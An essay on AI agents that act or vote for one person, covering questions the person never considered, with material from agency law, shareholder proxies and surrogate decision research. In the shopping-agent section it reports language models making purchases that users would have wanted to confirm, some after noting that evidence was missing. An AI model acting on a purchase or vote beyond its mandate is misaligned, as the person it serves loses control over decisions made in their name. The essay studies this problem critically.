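# What a personal value proxy should do on questions its principal never considered

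## What a personal value proxy is and when a question is new to it

A personal value proxy is an agent, usually an AI system, that acts or votes for one person using a learned model of what that person values. The person is the principal, and the mandate is the authority the principal has given the proxy, including its limits. People have long sent others to meetings and polls in their place. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, make it easy to do the same with software because they can apply a description of one person to a proposal, a purchase or an invitation.

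Many of the choices a proxy handles resemble ones the principal has already made. Eventually it faces an unconsidered question, which is a choice the principal has formed no view on and the proxy's record of the principal does not settle. The proxy can then extrapolate, inferring an answer from the principal's known values and acting on it. It can abstain, taking no position and letting the default outcome stand. Or it can ask the principal all or part of the question before acting.

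### The parts of a proxy

A working proxy has a record of the principal, a model built from that record, and a rule for acting on the model's predictions. The record contains the principal's past choices, interview answers and writing. The model may be a statistical model fitted to the record, or a general language model that receives the record along with each new question. The rule determines whether the proxy acts on a prediction at once, holds back when there is little evidence, or checks with the principal.

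Event Horizon is a company that runs voting agents for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs, online bodies whose members vote on shared funds and software). According to its *Technical specifications*, all the agents use the same language model and document library. They differ only in a description of the user's personality and a list of things the user has asked the agent to remember, which the software places before every prompt. When a proposal appears, each agent receives these texts with the proposal and its discussion threads, then votes for or against it, or abstains, and gives a written rationale. Agents vote automatically by default, even while their users are offline. In an announcement to the Arbitrum DAO, Event Horizon reported more than 120 agents in the first couple of weeks and said that users could override any decision.

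Other proxies deliberate, trade or manage a calendar. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where an agent interviews its user, keeps a free-text memory of the answers and writes opinions in online deliberations. The agent joins a deliberation on its own only if it judges the memory sufficient. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each, then bought and sold belongings for them, closing 186 deals without consulting anyone along the way. In *PEARL*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a scheduling agent that models its user as a list of written strategies, such as which attendees take priority. It fills in and revises the list as it sees more decisions.

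These systems have quite different rules. Event Horizon's agents respond to every proposal, Anthropic's traders never went back to ask their principals, and Habermolt's agents stay out when they judge that the memory contains too little. The rule matters most when the record doesn't cover the question. Two Event Horizon agents can vote differently only because their users' descriptions differ. If a description has no bearing on a proposal, the vote comes from the model default, which is the answer a language model gives when it has no information about the principal. The written rationale may not reveal this.

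*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines representation as making an absent person's preferences present in a decision through a proxy agent. It evaluates a proxy by comparing the expected value of the outcome when the person takes part with the expected value when the proxy does, and finding the largest gap across all the decision procedures and valuations under consideration. A smaller gap means a better proxy. The paper rejects word-for-word imitation as the test. That test is too strict, because much of what a person writes has no effect on the result, and also too lax, because small discrepancies can compound over several rounds of discussion.

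This definition assumes that, for every situation the procedure can produce, there is a fact about how the person would have behaved. If the person never considered a question, that fact may be unknown or may not exist. Event Horizon's announcement claims that 1,000 agents with 95% accuracy would represent users better than ten people voting for themselves. That claim depends on the same assumption, because accuracy means agreement with the vote the person would have cast. The 95% is hypothetical, and even a real 95% average could hide poor results on unfamiliar proposals if most proposals were routine.

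Some critics would object to an accurate proxy too. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, discuss four jobs that researchers have given language models in democratic politics. One is representation, which they describe as predicting a person's judgments on options that person has not seen. They conclude that the models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. Low and Duys, who built Habermolt, acknowledge in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that an agent may predict a person's preferences well and still have no mandate from that person. A digital twin, a model built from one person's data to predict that person's answers or choices, can therefore make a proxy's predictions without having the authority to act for that person. NEAR Foundation's draft *AI Governance Product Roadmap* plans separate products for prediction and authority: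 digital twins with private memory for voters, and a way for voters to grant a twin more or less agency on different issues.

### Five ways a question can be new

In machine learning, a case is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the cases the model was trained on, so the model's past accuracy can't be used to predict how well it will handle the new case. That label is too coarse for a proxy, because a question can be new in at least five ways, and each leaves the proxy with different evidence.

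The mildest case is a new option of a familiar kind. A principal who likes bullet points in work emails probably wants meeting summaries in outline form too. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), which tests how well assistants follow preferences over long interactions, gives this as an example of reasonable generalisation. Its example of over-generalisation is deciding that the same user is impatient and replying bluntly in casual chat. The criterion is that the new preference must follow from the same underlying reason as the old one, with no new and unverified assumptions. This is sensible, but applying it requires knowing the reason, which a record of choices often doesn't include. A principal who wants bullet points because she reads on a phone may also want short chat messages, but she may not if she uses bullet points because her manager expects them.

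A new fact can change what an old preference implies without changing the preference. Suppose a principal has always voted for gas boilers because they were the cheapest heating to run, and a new tariff makes heat pumps cheaper. She still wants cheap heating, but following her old votes would now get her the more expensive option. *STALE* (2026), a study of whether language-model agents notice that their memories are out of date, defines a broader class of such cases, which it calls implicit conflicts. In an implicit conflict, a new observation, combined with ordinary knowledge of the world, invalidates an earlier belief about the user, but nobody has said so in the conversation, whether by a correction or by a phrase such as "I no longer". Searching the record for explicit contradictions will miss these conflicts.

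Sometimes a proxy lacks a fact that its principal already knows. In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he owned. The agent had predicted his taste very well but did not know he had one. Anthropic notes that the interviews did not always draw out much detail, and the principal could not step in once trading began.

Two known values can also conflict in a way the principal has never faced. For example, a manager who has never missed a board call or a review with her own team may be invited to both for the same hour. Li and colleagues built a benchmark of such conflicts with ten synthetic users, each with a year of overlapping events and a hidden set of priority principles that determined which single event the user would accept. When five events overlapped, OpenAI's GPT-5 chose wrongly in 35% of decisions, compared with 80% for random guessing. None of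 the models that were not trained for the task improved consistently over the year, although they saw the results of earlier decisions. An agent trained for the task had an average error 55% lower than the best of them. The benchmark is easier than real life in one respect, because every user had fixed priorities before the calendar began and so each conflict had one correct answer. A real manager who has never had to rank the board against her team may have no ranking yet, and her perfect attendance at both would not help a proxy guess one.

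A question can also be new because it depends on a concept the principal does not have. Suppose a vegetarian has always refused meat and has never heard of meat grown from cells. Her refusals did not distinguish killing an animal from eating its flesh, because in her experience the two always came together. Now a canteen offers her meat produced without killing an animal. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "model splintering" for the way features and concepts shift as the world changes. Its proposed remedy, concept extrapolation, is the ability to take a concept or goal defined in one context and extend it safely to a more general one. The paper is about AI alignment in general, but the vegetarian's proxy has the same difficulty on a small scale, because her record has only one term, "no meat", for what are now two different things.

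Finally, the principal may have changed since the record was made. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, give the example of a user who enjoys Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and from then on prefers direct frameworks without ever saying so. To measure how often preferences shift like this, they followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they had planned and six preferences it might affect, then rated those preferences before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Because participants chose preferences they thought the event might affect, the figure probably overstates how readily preferences change in general, but it is high enough that a proxy relying on an interview several months old could be out of date.

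Li and colleagues then tested 25 language models on simulated users whose preferences had shifted in this way. Every model chose the outdated preference more often than it would have if its errors were spread evenly across the wrong options, and the best model answered 52.8% of the five-option questions correctly. Giving two of the newest models only the relevant conversations did not help, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. The models could find what the user had said but did not infer from it that the preference had changed.

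Principals also contribute to the problem. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a paper on democracy in DAOs, warns that principals who trust a voting agent too much may miss changes around them, and so fail to update their preferences or tell the agent about the update. If a principal later objects to an old vote, the objection alone doesn't show whether they are correcting the proxy or have changed their mind.

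These kinds have no sharp boundaries between them, and a single question can be new in more than one way. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, one of the researchers behind the idea, put small changes of setting and changes of ontology (the basic set of things a model recognises) on one continuum. He added that there is sometimes one clear way to extrapolate and sometimes several.

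### Why no single response is always right

Shopping agents illustrate the difficulty because they have close counterparts to the three responses: buying automatically, not buying, and confirming first. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) points out that an agent that always buys will overstep its authority, while one that always confirms gives the shopper back the work it was meant to take over. In the paper's example, an agent finds a discounted wide-toe sneaker for a shopper who dislikes stiff, narrow shoes. The sneaker closely matches her preferences, but whether the agent may buy it still depends on whether the product information settles her worry about fit, whether she can return the shoes, how the price compares with what she normally pays, and whether the time pressure is genuine.

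Shimizu and colleagues asked fifteen annotators to play the part of such shoppers and mark the furthest action they would allow without confirmation. Most judgments were "confirm first". Many of the sixteen language models tested made purchases that the annotators would have wanted to confirm, sometimes after flagging in their output that the evidence was missing. The annotators also disagreed about how much to allow without confirmation, so a single cautious setting would not suit everyone. They were role-playing from written profiles with none of their own money at stake, and real shoppers might choose differently.

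Asking first should not be a universal rule, even if most people want the agent to check with them. People appoint proxies largely because they do not want to attend to everything; Event Horizon moved to agents after concluding that its users wanted a voice without the work of governance. The principal may also be unreachable when the decision is due, or have no answer ready. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026), which examines how much of a decision people can safely hand to an agent, distinguishes preferences that a person can state in advance from those that a person constructs through exposure to options, reflection or experience. While a person is still constructing a preference, the wording of a question can sway it. Low and Duys give the example of a parent considering a proposed social media ban for under-15s. The parent leans towards the ban when asked about children's mental health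 online, and away from it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

A proxy that abstains avoids attributing to its principal a view they may not hold, but the decision goes ahead anyway, and the default outcome may be one the principal would have opposed. If it abstains on everything unfamiliar, the principal has no say whenever something new comes up. Extrapolating gives the principal a say without taking up their time. It is easiest to defend when the inference is short and a mistake is easy to undo. *Who Are We Recommending To?* describes fully delegable decisions in a roughly similar way, as those with explicit preferences, verifiable outcomes, and low stakes. Outside those conditions, extrapolating well depends heavily on whether the proxy can tell a real basis for speaking from a guess, an ability that Low and Duys say builders still have to teach their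 agents.

### Ana and the sensor proposal

Ana, an invented principal, belongs to a housing cooperative and has let a proxy vote for her. She has voted against hallway cameras and for lower fees. A new proposal would lower fees in return for licensing data from sensors in the flats to an insurer. Ana has never thought about such a trade.

The proposal puts two of her apparent values in conflict, and it may also stretch a concept. A hallway camera films people in a shared space, whereas the sensors would be inside the flats and send data to an outside company. Whether her objection to cameras applies to the sensors depends on what she disliked about cameras, and the vote alone doesn't show that. Her proxy can vote yes or no based on those earlier votes, withhold her vote and leave the decision to the other members, or ask Ana about the trade-off before voting.

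## What the proxy is authorised to decide when instructions are silent

Ana's proxy needs authority from her to vote on the sensor proposal, however well it predicts her. The common law of agency, which governs people who act for others, has detailed rules on the scope of such authority.

The standard American summary of those rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and subject to their control, and the other consents. Both parties must be persons, so software is probably not a legal agent, though the company that runs it may be. For the software itself, the rules serve as an analogy.

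An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to act as it does. Accurately predicting what the principal wants is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for authority. A company that buys a shopper's browsing history might predict which coat she will choose, but it has no authority to buy it for her, because she has communicated nothing to the company. An agent that reasonably misreads an instruction does have authority to act on that reading, even if the principal wanted something else.

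Section 2.02 of the Restatement, as reproduced in Open Casebook's teaching text *Agency* (2025), covers gaps in the instructions. It authorises the agent to do whatever the principal designated or implied, and to take acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The agent's understanding of those objectives must be reasonable at the time it decides how to act. It must follow what it knows the principal meant by an instruction or, if it doesn't know, read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context and its duty of loyalty.

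The casebook's examples show the limits of this authority. Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books, and Adam may sign a purchase contract although Paul never mentioned signing anything. But if the seller bullied Paul at school and has added a clause sending any claim about the bullying to arbitration, Adam has no authority to agree to that clause. The example resembles *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*, a 2018 case in which a tax and estate planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital's admission form. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign it.

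Ana's proposal is similar. She has let the proxy vote for her, so it is plainly authorised to vote on fees. If a yes vote also counted as her personal consent to release data from her own flat, the proxy would be agreeing to something much more like the arbitration clause. It might be authorised to vote but not to give that consent, however confident it was that she would accept both.

Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, describes an agent as an extension of the principal. In *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015), she contrasts agents with fiduciaries who stand in for a person and act in that person's best interests. An agent must interpret its instructions according to what the principal wants now. This is close to the delegate standard, under which a representative decides as the principal would, rather than by its own judgment of what serves the principal,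 as under the trustee standard. A model that predicts a person's choices is built for the delegate standard.

Because the principal's present wishes count, an agent's authority can lapse without anyone revoking it. Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, it ends when circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action. Language models tested on *HorizonBench* had trouble inferring from a life event that a preference had changed, and a proxy with that weakness could keep acting after its authority had ended.

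### When an agent should ask, and when it may act alone

Section 2.02 does not explicitly require an agent to seek instructions, but the word "reasonably" implies a duty to do so. An agent that guessed when a phone call could have settled the doubt will find it harder to show that its understanding was reasonable. Section 8.09 adds a duty to act only within actual authority, so an agent that is unsure of its limits has good reason to check before acting.

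Whether a proxy may act without instructions depends heavily on how unusual the action is. The textbook chapter *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* explains that a business manager may buy goods, hire and fire staff and pay debts without specific permission, but may not sell part of the business or move its premises. In its example, a hotel manager can order more stationery and perhaps adjust the letterhead, but can't rename the hotel and commission an artist to draw a new logo.

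This test doesn't depend on how hard the principal's answer is to predict. Ana's proxy might have no idea what she thinks about repainting the bicycle shed, even though a vote on it is ordinary cooperative business. The proxy might also be nearly certain that she would sell her flat for twice its value, and still need her express permission to sell.

Emergencies are an exception. According to the textbook, an agent may go beyond its normal authority if something unforeseen happens, it can't practicably reach the principal, and the action is reasonably necessary to prevent a substantial loss. The example is a trademark case, *G. H. Mumm Champagne v. Eastern Wine Corp.* (1943). A French champagne producer's contract with its American importer required the importer to report infringements and recommend a response, but did not expressly let it sue. When a competitor used a similar red stripe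 on its bottles, France was under German occupation and the importer could not contact the producer. The court allowed the importer to sue because the producer would otherwise have lost the protection of its property.

Some states have gone further by statute. Section 2320 of California's civil code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets an agent disobey instructions where this is "clearly for the interest of his principal" and there is no time to communicate. Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013) contains nearly the same rule, which the state has had since 1895. California and Montana are two of seven states with general codes of agency law, and DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, finds that courts in those states often reach the same results as courts applying the common law.

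Personal value proxies should rarely need the exception in the California rule. Software can message its principal in seconds, and missing an ordinary vote because she is on a plane will seldom cause her a substantial loss. The rule also replaces the principal's wishes with her interests, and so moves towards the trustee standard. A model trained to predict what Ana would choose may not be good at judging what would be best for her, especially when it proposes to override what she told it.

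### Blank boxes and late proposals at shareholder meetings

Company votes raise the same problem on a large scale. Few shareholders attend meetings, so a company's management usually asks them to sign a form that lets named people vote their shares. Lawyers call both the form and the person a proxy. In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 14a-4 (text on FindLaw) controls how much authority the form can give, and it treats several kinds of silence separately.

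The simplest case is a box left blank. Under paragraph (b)(1), the form must let the shareholder approve, reject or abstain on each matter, though separate rules apply to electing directors and deciding how often to vote on executive pay. If she signs without marking a choice, the people named on the form may vote her shares at their discretion, provided the form states in bold type how they intend to vote in that case. She accepts this default by signing, and nobody tries to predict what she would have wanted.

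Paragraph (c) covers matters that do not appear on the form. For an annual meeting, management may vote at its discretion on a matter if it did not receive notice of it by the deadline. This is usually 45 days before the anniversary of the date it sent out the previous year's materials, unless the company has set its own deadline. The proxy materials must warn shareholders that management may vote on such matters.

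Management can also have discretion to vote on a proposal that arrives in time, if the proxy statement describes the proposal and how management intends to vote. Management loses this discretion if the proposer commits to sending its own proxy materials to holders of enough shares to carry the proposal, and then shows that it has done so. Discretion also extends to small matters, such as the conduct of the meeting or replacing a nominee who can no longer serve.

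These rules define a matter as new by when the company learned of it, not by whether it resembles anything the shareholder has voted on before. This test is easy to apply, and it prevents management from leaving a known proposal off the form and then voting on it freely. A personal value proxy could use a similar cut-off, with discretion over amendments that appear after its principal's last chance to respond, but not over a proposal that has been on the agenda for a month.

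Under paragraph (d), a form can give authority for only one meeting, which must be the next one if it is an annual meeting, and only for the actions in the proxy statement and the matters allowed by paragraph (c). Paragraph (e) requires the form or the proxy statement to state that management will follow any choice the shareholder has marked.

Stockbrokers have a different rule, because many investors hold shares through a broker who is the recorded holder. The New York Stock Exchange's Rule 452 lets a broker vote a customer's shares on routine matters, such as ratifying the company's auditor, if the customer has received the materials and sent no instructions by the tenth day before the meeting. The broker cannot vote uninstructed shares on mergers, contested proposals or, since 2010, uncontested elections of directors at ordinary operating companies. Proskauer, a law firm, notes that narrowing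 brokers' discretion has made it harder for companies with many small investors to pass some proposals.

In British law, section 324A of the Companies Act 2006 requires a proxy to follow any voting instructions from the member who appointed them, but it doesn't cover cases where the member gave none. The government's model articles, a default constitution that companies may adopt, fill part of this gap by giving the proxy discretion on ancillary and procedural resolutions unless the appointment indicates otherwise. A duty to follow instructions guards against disobedience, but it gives the proxy no guidance on a substantive question the principal never considered.

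### ExxonMobil's standing instruction

American companies have long wanted a way round the one-meeting limit. According to Skadden, lawyers discussed the idea for years as "client directed voting", and the SEC asked for views on it in 2010. On 15 September 2025, SEC staff told ExxonMobil that they would not recommend enforcement action if the company let retail investors give one instruction covering future meetings. According to Arnold & Porter's *SEC Confirms No Enforcement Recommendation for the Exxon Mobil Retail Voting Program* (2025), the staff relied on the programme's safeguards: it was open only to retail investors, who had to opt in, would get annual reminders and could override the instruction at any meeting.

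Gibson Dunn's *SEC Staff Permits Groundbreaking Retail Shareholder Voting Program* (2025) describes a programme that lets a shareholder have her shares voted as the board recommends, either on every matter or on every matter except contested director elections and any acquisition, merger or divestiture that needs shareholder approval. The programme casts her vote on the day the company files its final proxy statement. She still receives the usual materials and can replace that vote by voting in the ordinary way. Joining is free, and investment advisers who vote on behalf of clients can't take part.

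Leaving the programme is also free. But Willkie's *Shifting from Manual to Automatic* (2025) points out that once a company has filed the proxy statement, it may stop shareholders from leaving for the upcoming meeting, so long as a shareholder can still override her vote with a proxy card. Exxon relied heavily on this right to override in its argument to the SEC. It said the programme did not break the rule against proxies lasting more than one meeting, because an enrolled shareholder could always vote for herself.

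Critics objected to the length of the authority and the lack of choice. Shuman, a lawyer at Winston & Strawn, reports that the shareholder group As You Sow and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility asked the SEC staff to withdraw the letter as contrary to Rule 14a-4(d). Seward & Kissel's *The Next Move in Retail Shareholder Voting* describes the concern that people who sign up may stop following the company and never learn what is on the next agenda, in which case their later votes would come from inaction.

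This is a serious objection to any proxy with an override, including Event Horizon's agents. An override protects a principal who sees the question, but it does very little for one who has stopped reading the notices.

A Florida police pension fund sued Exxon's directors in federal court in New Jersey in October 2025, accusing them of "sock-puppeting" small shareholders' votes without the disclosures federal law requires (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Exxon Mobil Shareholder Sues Board Over Automatic Voting Program*, 2025). In December another Florida pension fund sued the company, arguing that the automatic voting programme broke state and federal law because it gave investors no automatic way to vote against the board (Bloomberg Government, *Exxon Mobil Sued by Pension Over New Automatic Voting System*, 2025).

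In the complaint it filed in December, BFA Law adds that the SEC staff answered Exxon's request on the day they received it, and that their letter does not bind any court. Exxon asked to move that case to the Southern District of Texas. In a February 2026 filing, BFA Law (2026) opposed the move as an attempt to delay a ruling on whether the programme was legal. The litigation moved to Texas that August.

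By then the programme had been through its first annual meeting, in May 2026. More than 100,000 retail shareholders had enrolled, according to Manifest, a British proxy-voting firm. The ballot included a plan to move Exxon's legal home from New Jersey to Texas, which the company had announced only in March. Anyone who joined between September and March had therefore given an instruction on the move before the company proposed it. Most of them must have joined without considering the question, and the programme cast their votes with the board unless they intervened.

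*Exxon Wins Shareholder Backing for Legal Move to Texas* (The Daily Signal, 2026) reports that the move passed with 71.3% of the vote in preliminary results, although two large advisory firms had recommended voting against it. Investors also rejected a proposal to add more automatic voting options. These results don't show how much difference the programme made, because the enrolment figure counts people, not shares, and many of those people might have backed the board anyway.

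Exxon's programme doesn't model shareholders' values, which makes it cruder than a personal value proxy but more predictable. A shareholder who enrols knows how her shares will be voted even on a question nobody has thought of yet. Ana can't know how a proxy that extrapolates would vote on such a question, so giving it a standing mandate would require more trust.

### How much discretion people want to give

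The rules so far set default limits on what a proxy may do, which principals can usually widen or narrow. The best-known evidence on what principals choose comes from medicine. For *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, Sehgal, Galbraith and colleagues (1992) interviewed 150 mentally competent patients at seven dialysis centres. They asked each patient whether dialysis should continue if the patient developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and how much leeway the patient's doctor and surrogate (the person deciding on the patient's behalf) should have to override that answer if doing so would be in the patient's best interests.

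| Leeway to override the patient's stated choice | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| A little | 19% |
| A lot | 11% |
| Complete | 31% |

No single default would suit this group, because 39% wanted surrogates to have no leeway in following their directives and 31% wanted them to have complete leeway. Sehgal and colleagues recommended that doctors ask patients how strictly to follow their directives. A proxy could ask its principal the same question about each subject when it is set up.

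The patients were answering a hypothetical question about a relative or other person they trusted, so their answers are not direct evidence of how much leeway they would give software. The question was also about overriding a clear instruction, which takes more authority than filling a gap. Some of the 39% who allowed no overriding might have been happy to let a surrogate decide things they had never mentioned.

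Later work suggests at least as much willingness to delegate, though it used different questions and so isn't an exact replication. Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues (2000), in *Patients Who Want Their Family and Physician to Make Resuscitation Decisions for Them*, drew on two large American studies in which older and seriously ill hospital patients were asked whose decision should count if they lost the ability to decide. About 71% of patients in one study and 78% in the other would rather have their family and doctor decide about resuscitation than have their own stated preference followed.

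Some people may delegate decisions because they have no detailed instructions to give. *Nurse-led advance care planning with older people who have end-stage kidney disease*, a small trial with planning data for 17 patients, suggests this. The patients could describe their wishes in broad terms, such as continuing dialysis or not being kept alive in a vegetative state, but many could not say what they would want in specific hypothetical situations. Eight were content to let their family and medical staff decide in their best interests. If people delegate for this reason, asking them for a longer list of preferences would not produce a clearer mandate.

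### Why delegating everything is so demanding

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out when a rational principal should be willing to hand over every decision to an agent. It represents her values by a utility function *u*, which gives each outcome a number, and her beliefs by probabilities. She is willing to delegate everything if, for every set of options she might face, she expects at least as much utility from the agent's choice as from any option she could pick herself.

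According to the theorem, this requires the agent to prefer option *a* to option *b* whenever the principal would expect more utility from *a* after learning exactly what the agent believes and values. The condition must hold for every pair of options, because she might one day face any such pair. Even one disagreement that remains after she learns what the agent thinks breaks the condition.

The proof assumes that both parties maximise expected utility, that there are finitely many possible states of the world, and that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values. It also assumes that the set of options is rich enough and that delegating does not change which decisions come up. Herrmann and colleagues accept that real AI systems may have inconsistent preferences, but they treat the theorem as a benchmark. They argue that delegating to an opaque system would be harder to justify than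 delegating to the transparent, rational agent in the model.

Delegating a limited range of decisions is much easier. In one of the paper's examples, the principal thinks rain is 50% likely and will face a bet that pays 1 − *x* if it rains and loses *x* if it doesn't. If the probability of rain is *p*, the bet is worth *p* − *x* on average. The agent is well informed but far too cautious. In the principal's view, it puts the chance of rain at 60% when rain is certain and at 40% when rain is impossible.

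If *x* is 0.9, the agent refuses the bet even when it should take it. The principal, at 50%, would have refused it too, so she loses nothing by delegating. If *x* is 0.5, the agent takes the bet only when it will rain, and she gains. She does at least as well by delegating whatever *x* turns out to be, although they still disagree about some bets.

Better information can also fail to make up for different values. Suppose Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get 0. She always opens it and averages 2. Before deciding, Bob learns one amount that isn't in the box. If he shared Alice's values, his choices would earn her about 2.33 on average, so she should let him choose. Now suppose Bob's own payoff from opening is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, with equal probability. He then sometimes opens the box when Alice would be better off with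 it shut, or leaves it shut when she would gain from opening it. Across the twelve equally likely cases, his choices earn her about 1.92 on average, slightly less than she gets by choosing for herself.

The theorem is a reason to limit a personal value proxy's mandate by subject or stakes rather than let it decide whatever comes up. The narrower of Exxon's two options sets such a limit by excluding mergers and contested elections from the standing instruction. However, the theorem is hard to apply to unconsidered questions because it assumes that the principal already ranks every pair of options. If Ana has no ranking of lower fees against sensor data, the proxy has no ranking of hers to match.

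### What developers tell their models to do

A proxy built on a commercial language model also inherits rules from the company that trained the model. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that the company reorganised the document in October because more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the model's conduct. A model should serve what people value, within boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight, and should treat people's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what they value.

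This is close to section 2.02, which also requires the agent to act on a reasonable understanding of the principal's objectives, but the agency rule ties that understanding more firmly to what the principal has communicated. A model that was guided by "what people value" and gave too little weight to the words about instructions could begin acting on good predictions without the authority to do so.

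Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Claude should consider a person's underlying goals and unstated standards without assuming too much about what they really want, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time, it should look for ways to keep working, such as asking someone a question while it continues or making choices that are easy to reverse. The best time to stop for confirmation is usually just before a destructive action.

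The constitution tells Claude not to take high-stakes actions on its own that its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. Its principals include Anthropic and the business deploying the model as well as the user, so a proxy acting for one person must also stay within limits set by others. The phrase "would prohibit if asked" makes part of the model's authority depend on a prediction. When the user has never considered a question, the model has to use the same limited evidence to judge whether it may act and to decide how.

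## How well predictions of one person hold up on new questions

Researchers test how well a proxy knows its principal by having it predict the person's answer to a question, then asking the person and comparing the two answers. They have done this for decades with the relatives of hospital patients, and more recently with language models. The tests show how far a prediction can be trusted once it goes beyond the record, but not whether the person had a view before being asked.

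### Relatives predicting patients' choices

A patient's surrogate, often a spouse or an adult child, is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. To test how well surrogates do this, researchers ask a patient who can still decide what she would want in a hypothetical situation. For example, they might ask whether she would want doctors to revive her if her heart stopped while she was in a coma after a major stroke. They separately ask the surrogate to predict her answer.

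Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report a systematic review of 16 such studies, which put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and collected 19,526 paired responses. Surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin appointed under state law, and several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

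The average combines very different results for familiar and unfamiliar situations. Bravo, Arcand and colleagues (2012), in *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, note that surrogates in the same review were right 79% of the time about the patient's current health but only 58% of the time about dementia. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right 50% of the time. A daughter knows how her father copes with his present illness, but neither of them has seen how he would live with dementia.

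Later results are less consistent. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of surrogates that included dementia or another cognitive impairment. Median accuracy was 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%. In one study, surrogates were much more accurate on severe dementia (71%) than on stroke (36%). The studies used different questions and numbers of possible answers, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

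Both ends of the range come from a single study of 14 pairs. All the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, but only a third of those who heard a verbal description did. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that some errors on new questions come from misunderstanding the situation rather than misjudging the person.

The evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand about a patient's wishes helps surrogates predict them. The 16-study review found no benefit. Bravo and colleagues describe a trial in which patients filled in a form about their wishes with the surrogate present and explained their reasons, but this didn't improve the surrogates' predictions. In another trial, a trained nurse led two sessions and encouraged each pair in the second to discuss what the patient would want in different medical scenarios. Accuracy in that group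 was 84.5%, compared with 50% and 58% in the two other groups, one of which worked from the patient's completed form. The discussions probably helped because they covered situations similar to those in the test, which made the test questions less new.

Couples may know each other less well than they think. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, studied 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland whose partners had answered the same survey. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather well or very well. On average, respondents predicted their partner's exact rating, on a four-point scale of importance, for 5.1 of 11 preferences. They got 8.6 of 11 right if they only had to say whether something was important to their partner. Someone who had never met the partner could have got some of these right, because more than 90% of respondents rated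 certain items, such as being able to communicate, as important.

### When most people want the same thing

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. Suppose 90 of 100 patients want a treatment. Their surrogates know nothing about them as individuals, but they also say yes 90 times out of 100. By chance, both will say yes in 81% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9) and both will say no in 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they will agree 82% of the time. Kappa measures how far the observed agreement rises above that level:

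κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the surrogates agree with the patients in 82% of cases, kappa is 0. If they agree in 91%, it is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

The correction makes a great difference in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues, 2013). The researchers interviewed 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department, along with the relative or friend each had brought. In four imaginary stroke scenarios, both chose between tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, and an alternative. They agreed 76.5% of the time overall. The study's counts also show how well the simpler rule of giving every patient the most common choice would have done.

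| Choice in the scenario | Surrogate agreed with patient | Majority choice for everyone | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| Drug or clot-removal procedure | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| Drug or ordinary clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| Drug or adaptive clinical trial | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

In the first scenario, only five patients refused the drug, and just one of their surrogates also refused it. The simple rule is more accurate than the surrogates in all four scenarios, but it relies on hindsight because someone must first find out what most patients want. For a fairer comparison, Shalowitz and colleagues wrote a crude rule from existing polls of the American public. It was right in 78.5% of cases, against 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios.

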